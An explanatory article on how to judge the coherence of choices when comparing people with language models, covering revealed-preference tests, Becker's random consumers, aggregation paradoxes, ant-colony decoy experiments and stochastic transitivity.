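# Individual and aggregate coherence in comparisons of people with language models

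## What is being compared: choices, respondents and levels

In economics and psychology, a decision-maker's choices are coherent when one stable ranking of the options, or one utility function (a rule that gives each option a number, with the highest-numbered option always chosen), could have produced them all. Economists have looked for coherence in grocery spending, laboratory volunteers, children, rats and pigeons, and more recently in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, reported that a model's spending choices were more coherent than those of a sample of Americans.

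Comparing people with a language model requires a respondent on each side. On the human side, a respondent is clearly one person. A model can give any number of answers under any number of instructions, and the answers differ, so researchers have to decide whether a set of them represents one person or many.

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 times whether it would take $50 today or $60 in a month, and 600 of the answers are "today". She also has 1,000 answers from people, and 600 of those are "today". If 1,000 people each answered once, she cannot tell whether 600 of them are impatient and 400 patient, or whether each of them would take the $50 six times in ten. If ten people each answered 100 times, she can check whether six always chose the $50 and four never did, or whether all ten wavered. Either pattern can produce 600 "today" answers, so the model's total is consistent with both.

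### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model continues text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The researcher supplies a prompt, which consists of the question and any instructions. The instructions often include a persona, or role, which is the character the model is to answer as. Chen and colleagues told their model to act as "a human decision maker", and in some variants as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. Without such an instruction, a model answers as its default assistant character, which also counts as a persona.

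The pick is usually a random draw. If "today" has probability 0.6 and "in a month" 0.4, asking repeatedly gives a mixture of answers even though the question and the model stay the same. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Higher values even out the probabilities, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so reusing a seed repeats the same draws. Cohere, a company that sells access to models, says in its documentation that consecutive requests with the same seed will return identical output, but warns that a model update may change the output. Researchers also use "seed" loosely for one repeated draw, as in "we ran 100 seeds".

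Temperature 0 ought to remove the variation, and Chen and colleagues chose it for their main condition because they believed it gave deterministic answers. In practice, some variation remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to server traffic. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the order of addition depends on the batch's size, which varies with traffic. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's page, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs.

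Engineers can fix this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that repeats its answers exactly for a given seed, even at temperatures above 0, but runs about 34 per cent slower on average. This helps researchers who run models on their own machines, although they often have less control over commercial models than they had in 2023. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When researchers ask one of these models the same question 1,000 times, the provider's settings determine the spread of answers.

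### Coherent choices from a menu

Coherence can only be judged across several choices that bear on each other. The best-known condition on such choices is transitivity, which requires that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. Three pairwise questions allow eight patterns of answers. *Measurements of Rationality*, a study of individual differences in decision-making, lists the six that are transitive. The other two are cycles: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer therefore passes three times in four, so a high pass rate on a single triple is weak evidence of coherence. *Measurements of Rationality* used seven triples, and a person tossing coins would pass seven unrelated triples about 13 per cent of the time.

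Another condition, which economists call property alpha, is that an option someone chooses from a large set should also be their choice from any smaller set that contains it. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, write it as follows, with c(A) for the choice from menu A: if a is in B, B is a subset of A, and a = c(A), then a = c(B). They illustrate a violation with an old example. A diner offered chicken or steak takes chicken, but when offered chicken, steak or frogs' legs, the same diner takes steak. No single ranking of the three dishes yields both choices. The diner's pairwise choices are all transitive (chicken over steak, steak over frogs' legs, chicken over frogs' legs), so a test that used only pairs would miss the violation. The diner may have a good reason for the switch, if frogs' legs on a menu are a sign of a good kitchen.

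Pairwise choices that run in a circle also violate property alpha, provided the data include the choice from all three options. Whichever option the person takes from the full set, they rejected it in one of the pairs. Caliari and Petri rely on the economist Amartya Sen's 1971 proof that a set of choices satisfies property alpha if and only if one ranking without ties could have produced it.

### Spending choices: GARP and the CCEI

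Many experiments, including that of Chen and colleagues, use budgets instead of short menus. The respondent gets some money, sees the prices of two goods, and decides how much of each to buy. The test for such data is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. If someone buys bundle x when another bundle y would have cost no more at the same prices, the purchase directly reveals a preference for x over y. If purchases reveal a preference for x over y and for y over z, they also reveal a preference for x over z through a chain. GARP requires that if the data reveal a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, then x cost at least as much as y when the person bought y.

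*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* uses bundles of milk and cookies to introduce consistency. In an example with the same two goods, a shopper has $10 to spend on each of two days.

| Day | Glass of milk | Cookie | Basket bought | Spent | Price of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 milk, 4 cookies | $10 | $5 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 5 milk, no cookies | $10 | $8 |

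On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and kept $5, so Monday's purchase reveals a strict preference for Monday's basket. On Tuesday the shopper could have bought Monday's basket and kept $2, so Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference, and the two purchases together violate GARP. If the shopper had instead bought six glasses and two cookies on Monday and two glasses and six cookies on Tuesday, each basket would have cost $14 on the other day. Neither purchase would then have revealed a preference between the two baskets, and the data would have satisfied GARP.

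The Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, replaces a pass-or-fail result with a score between 0 and 1. The analyst multiplies every budget by the same factor e, and counts a purchase of x as revealing a preference for x over y only if y would have cost no more than e times what the person spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, once e drops below 0.8, the shopper's Tuesday budget is under $8 and no longer covers Monday's basket. Tuesday's purchase then reveals no preference over Monday's basket, so the contradiction disappears and the CCEI is 0.8. Monday's comparison holds until e drops below 0.5, but the contradiction requires both comparisons.

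GARP matters because of Afriat's theorem, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out for use on language models. Under the theorem, choices pass GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced them (concave meaning, roughly, that an even mix of two bundles is worth at least the average of the two). A pass does not show that the utility function is sensible, and Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom and have terrible goals. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) equates a pass with "perfect decision-making", which is accurate only in this narrow sense.

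Chen and colleagues explain that a CCEI of 0.95 means there is a utility function that ranks each chosen bundle above any bundle that was more than 5 per cent cheaper. The index measures the size of the contradictions and not their number, so a person with one contradiction and a person with fifty can get the same score. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions common interpretations of the index and breaks it into two steps. The first finds shrink factors that remove the contradictions, which may differ from choice to choice, and the second reduces these factors to a single number. Andrews adds that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a comparison holds with exact equality of cost.

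### From answers to respondents

To compute any of these scores for a model, a researcher has to gather a set of answers, called a run, and treat them as one respondent's. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices, and they computed one CCEI for each run of 25 choices. They collected 100 runs in each of four domains, or 10,000 choices in total: risky assets, money now or a month later, money for oneself or for another person, and meat and tomatoes. They gave the same tasks to 347 people, some of whom saw the prices or the options in a different format. Andrews reports that the model's average CCEI was above 0.997 in every domain. The model's estimated tastes also varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person.

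That last comparison sets 100 runs of one model against a sample of different people. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) also took 100 runs from each model, on each of several personality questionnaires, but it treats each model as one entity and compares the spread of its scores with the spread when the same person retakes a test. The two studies collect data in nearly the same way but differ in whether they count a second run as another person or as the same person on another day.

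*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) distinguishes three units. The unit of observation is a single response to a single item in a single session. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that the researcher samples or manipulates independently. Depending on the design, it may be the model, the wording of the prompt or the session. The unit of analysis is the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. A volunteer who reads 40 sentences yields 40 observations but is still one participant, and Lin applies the same reasoning to a model that answers 40 prompts in a session. Analysing the 40 observations as if they came from 40 independent participants is called pseudoreplication.

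### Variation within a person and between people

People do not always answer a repeated question the same way either. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* notes that someone who faces the same choice between A and B several times will often choose A on some occasions and B on others, even though their preferences have not changed. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, an experiment on choices under uncertainty, subjects who saw certain questions twice gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. Those questions were hard because the procedure had steered each subject close to indifference, so the figure does not show how consistent people are on easy choices. Still, varying answers do not by themselves make a model unlike a person.

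This wobble is variation within a person. Heterogeneity is lasting variation between people, as when one person prefers money now, another prefers to wait, and both would give the same answer next week. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates the difference with a spreadsheet that has 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. The average down a column describes the group at one moment, and the average along a row describes one person over time. The two averages coincide only if everyone follows the same dynamics and nobody's pattern drifts. For example, if a fifth of a population smokes, that does not mean each person smokes for a fifth of their life.

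Psychologists have found large differences between patterns within a person (along a row) and patterns across people (down a column). *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* recounts that faster people tend to be more accurate, yet each person makes more mistakes when they speed up. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* cites an analysis of six samples in which variance was up to four times larger within individuals than across the group. A researcher can fill in a similar spreadsheet for a language model, with seeds as the columns and perhaps prompts or personas as the rows, but whether each row counts as a respondent is disputed.

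Individual coherence is the coherence of the full set of choices that one respondent made. Aggregate coherence is the coherence of choice shares. A choice share is the fraction of pooled answers that pick a given option from a given set, such as the 0.6 for "today" in the payment question. If the researcher extends that question to a set of related ones, and each of her 1,000 people still answers only one, she can test only aggregate coherence. She can test both kinds if ten people answer all the questions repeatedly. The two results can differ. Caliari and Petri prove that pooled choices can look rational when every individual is irrational. Pooling can also make coherent individuals look incoherent.

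A researcher testing a language model has to decide what counts as the individual before she can say whether she has tested individual or aggregate coherence. There are four main views. The first is that a model is a single subject, whose answers vary between random seeds as a person's vary from day to day. The second is that a model is a crowd, so its pooled answers should be compared with those of a population. The third is that each persona is a separate subject, so the researcher tests for coherence within a persona and does not expect it across personas. The fourth is that a model should not be assumed to be either a subject or a crowd, and that anyone who uses either description must first show that the answers fit it.

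## How consistent totals arise from inconsistent individuals

*Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish translation of a 1962 English article by the economist Gary Becker, addresses the common objection to economics that real households do not maximise anything. Becker accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what a market of such households would look like.

His "impulsive" household spends its whole fixed income on two goods at given prices, and every way of dividing the money between them is equally likely. One such household's purchases can't be predicted, but the average over many households can, because it lies almost exactly at the middle of the budget line. With income m and price p, a household can buy at most m/p of a good, so the average purchase is m/(2p).

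A perfectly rational consumer could have the same demand as the average of the dice-rollers. Suppose someone's utility is the quantity of one good multiplied by the quantity of the other, which is an example of what economists call Cobb-Douglas utility. If they have m to spend, and spend s on the first good, at price p, and m − s on the second, at price q, their utility is s(m − s)/(pq), which is largest when s is half of m. They therefore spend half their money on each good whatever the prices, and buy m/(2p) of the first. Since the dice-rollers' average demand is the same, it passes every test of coherence that this consumer's demand passes.

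Shoppers who choose by rolling dice can be inconsistent individually even when their average is consistent. Take the milk and cookies again, with $10 to spend each day, milk at $1 and cookies at $2 on Monday, and the prices reversed on Tuesday. A shopper violates GARP if she spends less than a third of her money on milk on Monday and more than two-thirds on milk on Tuesday. For a random shopper, each of these has a probability of one in three, so one random shopper in nine violates GARP within two days. Any low-milk Monday contradicts any high-milk Tuesday, so the chance of a violation grows as days are added. After twelve Mondays and twelve Tuesdays, more than 98 per cent of random shoppers have violated GARP. The average basket is five glasses of milk and two and a half cookies on Mondays, and two and a half glasses and five cookies on Tuesdays. Each basket would have cost $12.50 on the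 other day, which is more than the $10 budget, so the two don't contradict each other and the average has a perfect CCEI of 1.

### How far the result stretches

The die does not have to be fair, as Peck (2006) proves briefly in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*. Let a be the share of income that a household happens to spend on the first good, and let ā be the mean of a. The household buys a·m/p, so the average purchase is ā·m/p, which is what a Cobb-Douglas consumer who always spends the share ā buys. This holds for any distribution of a, provided there are enough households. Peck (2018) requires a large number, although 100 would be enough here, because the average share of 100 households rolling fair dice mostly falls within three percentage points of a half.

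Peck's proof also requires the distribution of a to stay the same when prices change. Suppose shoppers take a high price as a sign of quality and, on both days, spend an average of 80 per cent of their money on the more expensive good. The average basket is then two glasses and four cookies on Monday, and four glasses and two cookies on Tuesday. Each would have cost only $8 on the other day, so the average violates GARP. Averaging still cancels the random part of the shoppers' behaviour, but it doesn't remove their shared tilt towards the more expensive good.

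In Becker's other model, households follow habit instead of impulse. An "inert" household buys what it bought before whenever it still can. Suppose the price of milk rises and every household gets just enough extra income to keep the old average basket affordable. Households that used to buy little milk carry on as before, but those that used to buy a lot can no longer afford their old baskets, so average milk purchases will tend to fall. Becker calculates that a 10 per cent price rise cuts them by about 30 per cent if the households start out evenly spread along the budget line and those that have to move end up, on average, in the middle of the new line. Neither impulsive nor inert households consult a preference, but their purchases still respond to prices because prices determine what they can afford. Sundstrom (2014), in *Gary Becker, RIP*, concludes that much of the behaviour in the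 textbook theory of the consumer comes from the budget, not from the rule for choosing within it.

An early critic, Israel Kirzner, accepted the argument for given prices but objected that random and habitual buying cannot explain where those prices come from. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, answer him with a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, who programmed robot traders to make random bids and offers within a budget constraint. After a few rounds, the robots traded close to the equilibrium price, much as human traders do. This answers Kirzner's objection for at least one kind of auction.

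Peck observes that the average can describe either one individual who makes many random choices or a large population of identical individuals who each choose at random. Peck also points out a formal similarity to a model by Werner Hildenbrand in which the consumers differ. To extend the comparison, suppose that each shopper spends a fixed share of income on milk for life, with the shares spread evenly across the population from zero to 100 percent. Each shopper is perfectly coherent, yet on any given day their purchases are scattered along the budget line in the same way as those of shoppers who choose at random, so the two populations have the same average and the same spread.

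### Diners whose contradictions cancel

Becker's argument depends on budgets, which menu choices don't involve. Caliari and Petri worked out exactly when menu choices leave the same ambiguity. Their example builds on the diner who switches from chicken to steak when frogs' legs are on the menu, and it compares two populations. In the first, half the members rank chicken first, then steak, then frogs' legs, and the other half rank steak first, then chicken, then frogs' legs. In the second, the members have no rankings. When frogs' legs are on the menu, half of them switch from chicken to steak, like that diner, and the other half switch from steak to chicken.

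| Menu | Ranks chicken first | Ranks steak first | Switches to steak | Switches to chicken | Choice shares in either population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | chicken | steak | steak | chicken | half chicken, half steak |
| Chicken, steak | chicken | steak | chicken | steak | half chicken, half steak |
| Chicken, frogs' legs | chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken | all chicken |
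| Steak, frogs' legs | steak | steak | steak | steak | all steak |

Everyone in the population of switchers violates property alpha. A restaurant that kept only its totals could not tell which population it was serving.

Consistent totals can arise from diners who are all inconsistent only if the diners split evenly between chicken and steak. Suppose that 51 of 100 diners pick chicken from the full menu, and 51 pick chicken from the pair. That makes 102 chicken choices among 100 diners, so at least two diners must have picked chicken both times. Everyone prefers both chicken and steak to frogs' legs, so those two have chosen consistently throughout and are rational. By the same arithmetic, at least 20 of the 100 must be rational if the split is 60/40.

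To get a general condition, Caliari and Petri in effect count matches. Pick any ranking, and set aside the menu that contains only its two lowest options, because a choice from that menu cannot clash with the ranking's choices elsewhere. If there are K menus altogether, K − 1 remain. Somebody who matches the ranking on all of them is rational, so an irrational person matches it on K − 2 at most. If everybody is irrational, the average number of matches per person is also at most K − 2. An analyst can read this average off the totals by adding up, over the K − 1 menus, the share of people who chose what the ranking would choose. In symbols, with ρ(c_P(A), A) for the share of people who choose from menu A what ranking P would choose, and with the sum running over those K − 1 menus:

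Σ ρ(c_P(A), A) ≤ K − 2, for every ranking P.

Caliari and Petri prove that the condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If the inequality holds for every ranking, some population with no rational members could have produced the totals. In the restaurant example, K is 4, so the limit is 2. With an even split, the sum for the chicken-first ranking is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, which just meets the limit. With the 51/49 split, the sum is 2.02, and the excess of 0.02 is the smallest possible share of rational diners.

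They call these inequalities correlation bounds, since the sum is large when many people's choices line up with one ranking. An economist would call the original restaurant population a random utility model, meaning that its choice shares arise from a probability distribution over rankings. Wholly irrational people can produce the same choice shares as such a model if, and only if, its rankings are sufficiently uncorrelated. The two rankings in the restaurant agree about frogs' legs, and irrational people can match the shares only if the population is split exactly 50/50 between them. If the second group instead holds the exact reverse of the first group's ranking (frogs' legs, steak, chicken), irrational people can match the shares as long as each group makes up at least a third of the population. If no single ranking belongs to more than a quarter of the population, an irrational population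 could always have produced the same totals.

Inconsistent individuals can produce consistent totals even when a large majority makes the same choice on every menu. Four dishes can form eleven menus of two or more. If 90 per cent of diners share a ranking and the other 10 per cent hold its exact reverse, then on every menu 90 per cent choose the majority's favourite and 10 per cent choose its least favourite. The same totals arise from ten equal groups who all follow the majority's ranking, except that each group picks the worst dish from one menu, a different menu for each group. One group also picks the worst dish from the eleventh menu, which offers only the two lowest-ranked dishes. Every diner in these ten groups violates property alpha.

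These diners are irrational only by a strict standard, though, since most of them depart from an ordinary ranking on just one menu in eleven. Property alpha is a pass-or-fail test, so the theorem counts a person as irrational after a single violation. Caliari and Petri also describe their minimum as conservative and expect the true share of rational people to be higher.

### Ants and decoys

Nobody in the restaurant ever orders frogs' legs, but their presence changes what the switchers order. Biologists test animals with similar options, called decoys. A decoy resembles one of the existing options but is clearly worse, which makes that option look good by comparison. An animal with a stable ranking should ignore the decoy.

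Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* are convenient to study because a colony of 50 to 200 fits inside a nutshell and has to choose a new home when the old one breaks. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports an experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered 26 colonies two artificial nests. Nest A had a dark interior, which ants like, but a large entrance that is hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but a bright interior. The colonies split about evenly between the two nests. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest similar to B with an even brighter interior, and found no effect on the colonies' choices.

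Totals are least informative about individual members when the split is even, and here the members are colonies. The split would have stayed even if the decoy had made some colonies switch from A to B and equally many switch from B to A. That would be an odd coincidence, since a decoy should push every colony in the same direction, but the even split alone does not rule it out.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, added the comparison with single ants. They gave intact colonies and isolated workers the same difficult choice between two nests, with and without an unattractive decoy. The decoy changed which of the two nests isolated workers preferred but did not change the colonies' preference.

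Sasaki and Pratt stress that the isolated ants' errors were systematic, so the decoy effect would remain if a researcher pooled the choices of many isolated ants. Cancellation therefore cannot explain this result. In a colony, scouts search separately, and when enough of them converge on a site, they start carrying their nestmates there. A scout typically knows only one site, so she has nothing to compare it with and the decoy cannot mislead her. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* describes a simulation of a similar arrangement, in which each unit can only accept or reject an option. Adding a third, inferior option changed some units' choices but not the collective's preference.

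An isolated ant is therefore not quite equivalent to an ant in a colony. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* cautions that a worker rarely decides alone and did not evolve to do so. The experiment shows that ants that would be incoherent on their own can form a coherent colony, but not that they behave incoherently while they are part of it.

In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) had colonies and isolated ants choose the better of two nests, and varied how much better it was. Colonies chose the better nest more often than single ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. Using a mathematical model, the researchers attribute both results to positive feedback, in which ants recruit others to a site and the recruits bring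 still more. This feedback amplifies a slight advantage that no single ant could reliably detect, but it can also amplify an early lead that the worse nest has gained by luck, leaving the colony stuck with that nest.

This experiment measured accuracy, which is different from coherence. An ant that always prefers the worse nest is coherent but inaccurate. Feedback can disturb coherence as well. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows that the strength of feedback that gives a group the best chance of finding the best option depends on the number of options. The group's preference can change when that number changes, which makes the group look irrational in the same way as the diner faced with frogs' legs.

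### Unstable opinions and stable polls

People answering an opinion poll do not influence one another as they answer, so if their totals are more consistent than their individual answers, the explanation has to be that individual inconsistencies cancel out. The political scientist Philip Converse documented such inconsistencies in a 1964 essay, *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart, which would not be expected if people had been gradually changing their minds. For one question, on the role of government in housing and electric power, Converse found that the data fitted a simple model in which a minority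 had fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if by tossing a coin.

In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro collected more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had asked repeatedly in the same words. For over half of these questions, they found no significant change in the public's overall answers. To explain this, they proposed that each person has a long-run leaning, that passing influences push individual answers to one side or the other, and that these pushes cancel out in a large sample.

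Converse's findings are easy to reconcile with Page and Shapiro's. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 respondents have fixed opinions, 140 in favour of a policy and 60 against, and that the other 800 answer by tossing a coin. About 540 will say they are in favour. If the pollster asks the same people again, hundreds will change their answers, but the total in favour will usually be within three percentage points of the first. Most respondents are in favour, as are most of those with fixed opinions, but the random answers reduce the majority from 70 per cent to 54.

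Now suppose that the 800 share a mild bias, perhaps because the same misleading news story has reached all of them, and that each is in favour with a probability of 0.4. The expected total falls to 460 and the majority changes sides. The new total is just as stable as the old one. Stability therefore shows that the random part of people's errors has averaged out, and leaves open whether they also share an error. The political scientist Larry Bartels tried to measure the shared part in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), by estimating how Americans would have voted in six presidential elections if they had been fully informed. Individual voters deviated from this benchmark by about ten percentage points on average. Much of the deviation cancelled in the totals, but sitting presidents still did about five points better than they would have done with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost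 two points better. (Repeated answers from one language model have an obvious common source of error in the model itself.)

Researchers also disagree about whether Converse's respondents held real opinions. Converse thought many of them had none. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most did have opinions but reported them unreliably, and that much of the instability came from vague questions, which people with real opinions could answer either way. The total can be stable under either account.

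### What can be inferred from a coherent total

Some totals limit how inconsistent the individuals can be. If 95 per cent of the diners choose chicken from the full menu and 95 per cent choose it from the pair, at least 90 per cent chose it both times. This inference requires lopsided totals, but people usually wonder about the individuals when the totals are evenly divided. Inferring totals from individuals is no safer, since people who each rank the options consistently can produce totals in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

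The members' rationality may not matter much for predicting other totals. If the price of milk goes up, a dairy can expect to sell less of it whether its customers maximise utility, choose at random or buy out of habit. Murray (2024), in *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, quotes Becker's statement that the main evidence that households behave as if they were rational is equally good evidence that they behave as if they were irrational. Becker still regarded his result as a defence of standard economics. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues that this is a strange way to defend the assumption of rationality, since Becker had just proved it superfluous, and proposes that economists avoid relying on the assumption until someone provides independent support for it.

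Judgements about welfare do need that support. If half the diners really rank chicken first, giving them chicken benefits them. If they are switchers, what they want depends on what else is on the menu, so it is unclear what would benefit them. Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", and Sundstrom warns against reading too much into the second half of the sentence. Markets are rational if that means only that demand falls when prices rise. It does not follow that they are efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off, because that conclusion requires each buyer to choose what is best for them.

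*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments in which economists also tested individuals directly, with Becker's random consumer as the rival hypothesis. Such a test needs many purchases from each person, because most people who choose by rolling dice won't violate GARP in just one Monday and one Tuesday. The restaurant's case is easier, because a diner shows whether she is a switcher by ordering once from the full menu and once from the chicken-and-steak pair.

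When a researcher draws 1,000 separate answers from a language model for each of those two menus, no individual diner links an answer on one menu to an answer on the other. If both sets of answers divide evenly between chicken and steak, she can pair them so that every pair satisfies property alpha or so that every pair violates it. If she pairs them at random, about half the pairs will violate it.

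## How inconsistent totals arise from consistent individuals

Pooling individually consistent rankings can also produce an inconsistent total. The French mathematician Condorcet published the standard example in 1785. A group divides into three equal camps, and each camp has its own ranking of three options.

| Question | Camp ranking A, B, C | Camp ranking B, C, A | Camp ranking C, A, B | Pooled answers |
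|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | B | A | 2/3 choose A |
| B or C? | B | B | C | 2/3 choose B |
| A or C? | A | C | C | 1/3 choose A |

Each camp's answers are transitive, but the majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A researcher who treated the pooled answers as one person's would conclude that this person has circular preferences, although nobody in the group does.

The example belongs to social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of collective decision procedures. In an election, the circle means that whichever option wins, two-thirds of the voters would have preferred some other option. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters with consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majorities, so the direction of the majorities never shows that the voters are inconsistent, although the size of the majorities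 sometimes does.

### Transitivity for choice shares

Ordinary transitivity applies to single choices. To extend it to shares, let p(A, B) be the share of answers that pick A over B, and suppose that p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least 1/2.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A, C) to be at least as large as the larger of p(A, B) and p(B, C).

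Condorcet's shares violate both conditions, because p(A, C) is only 1/3.

The conditions are easiest to understand for one person whose choices vary. Suppose each option has a fixed place on this person's scale of value, and their choices vary more when two options are closer together. If A is above B and B is above C, then A and C are the furthest apart, so the person should choose A over C more reliably than A over B or B over C, as strong stochastic transitivity requires.

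People may also waver because two options are hard to compare. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, but two that differ in brand, speed and storage are not, even if one is clearly better for the buyer. Economists allow for this by dividing the difference in value by a difficulty that depends on the pair:

p(x, y) = F((u(x) − u(y)) / c(x, y)),

where u is value, c is difficulty, and F rises with its argument and equals 1/2 at zero. A high enough difficulty can bring p(A, C) down close to 1/2 but never below it, so such a person satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and may violate the strong version. The reason for the wavering matters in practice. Someone who can't decide between two health plans of nearly equal value loses little by picking the worse one, but may lose a lot if the plans were merely hard to compare.

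### KitKat, M&M's and Fruit Snacks

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that economists usually estimate this kind of difficulty from pooled data, as if all the answers came from one person. One of Si's examples uses an experiment by John Clithero (2018), in which 31 volunteers saw every pair from a set of 17 snacks once and chose the one they would rather eat. Of the volunteers, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks.

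These shares satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the strong version, which would require KitKat to beat Fruit Snacks with a share of at least 0.84. Four groups of people whose preferences never change would give the same shares. But a researcher who treated the 31 volunteers as one person might conclude that this person finds it easy to compare two chocolate snacks and hard to compare chocolate with fruit.

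| Ranking, best first | Share of people | Number out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% | 18 |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 7 |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 5 |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% | 1 |

Everyone except the five people in the third row prefers KitKat to M&M's, which is 26 of 31 people (0.84). Eighteen prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks (0.58), and 19 prefer KitKat to Fruit Snacks (0.61). Nobody in this population finds any comparison hard. KitKat does worse against Fruit Snacks than against M&M's because 12 people like Fruit Snacks best, and most of them still prefer KitKat to M&M's.

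Groups other than Si's four could also produce these shares. For example, 13 people could hold the ranking in the first row, 12 the ranking in the second, and one the ranking in the fourth, while the other five rank M&M's first, then KitKat, then Fruit Snacks. Consistent people could therefore have produced the totals, but we can't tell from the totals alone which rankings they held.

Replacing KitKat with Reese's gives a real Condorcet cycle. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. These shares violate even weak stochastic transitivity, so a single person with a stable scale of value could not have produced them, however hard the comparisons were. But 31 consistent people could have produced them if 23 were spread almost evenly over Condorcet's three rankings and the other eight over the reverse rankings.

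### The triangle inequality

Consistent people can't produce every set of shares. Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Anyone with a ranking agrees with at most two of them, because agreeing with all three would be a circle. They also agree with at least one, because rejecting all three would be the reverse circle. If everybody agrees with one or two of the statements, the average number of agreements per person also lies between one and two. That average is the sum of the three shares, so

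1 ≤ p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

If each person ranks three options consistently, the shares of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A can add up to at most 2. Economists call this the triangle inequality. The shares in Condorcet's example add up to exactly 2, so no cycle of three equal majorities of consistent people can have larger majorities than his.

Suppose that A beats B with a share of 0.9, B beats C with 0.9, and A beats C with only 0.6. Then p(C, A) is 0.4 and the sum is 2.2, which is over the limit. If 100 people answered all three questions, ten chose B over A and ten chose C over B, so at least 80 chose both A over B and B over C. If those 80 were consistent, they would all choose A over C, and A's share against C would be at least 0.8. Because that share is only 0.6, at least 20 people must have chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A.

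A single person whose choices vary could produce the same shares if they value A above B and B above C but find A and C hard to compare. Differences between people and difficult comparisons therefore explain overlapping but distinct sets of data.

| p(A, B), p(B, C), p(A, C) | Could come from one person who finds some pairs harder | Could come from consistent people who differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | yes | yes |
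| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | no | yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | yes | no |
| 0.65, 0.65, 0.1 | no | no |

The shares in the last row require both explanations. Si reproduces them with two people who have different tastes and each find one pair hard. One gives shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the other gives 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, and each satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

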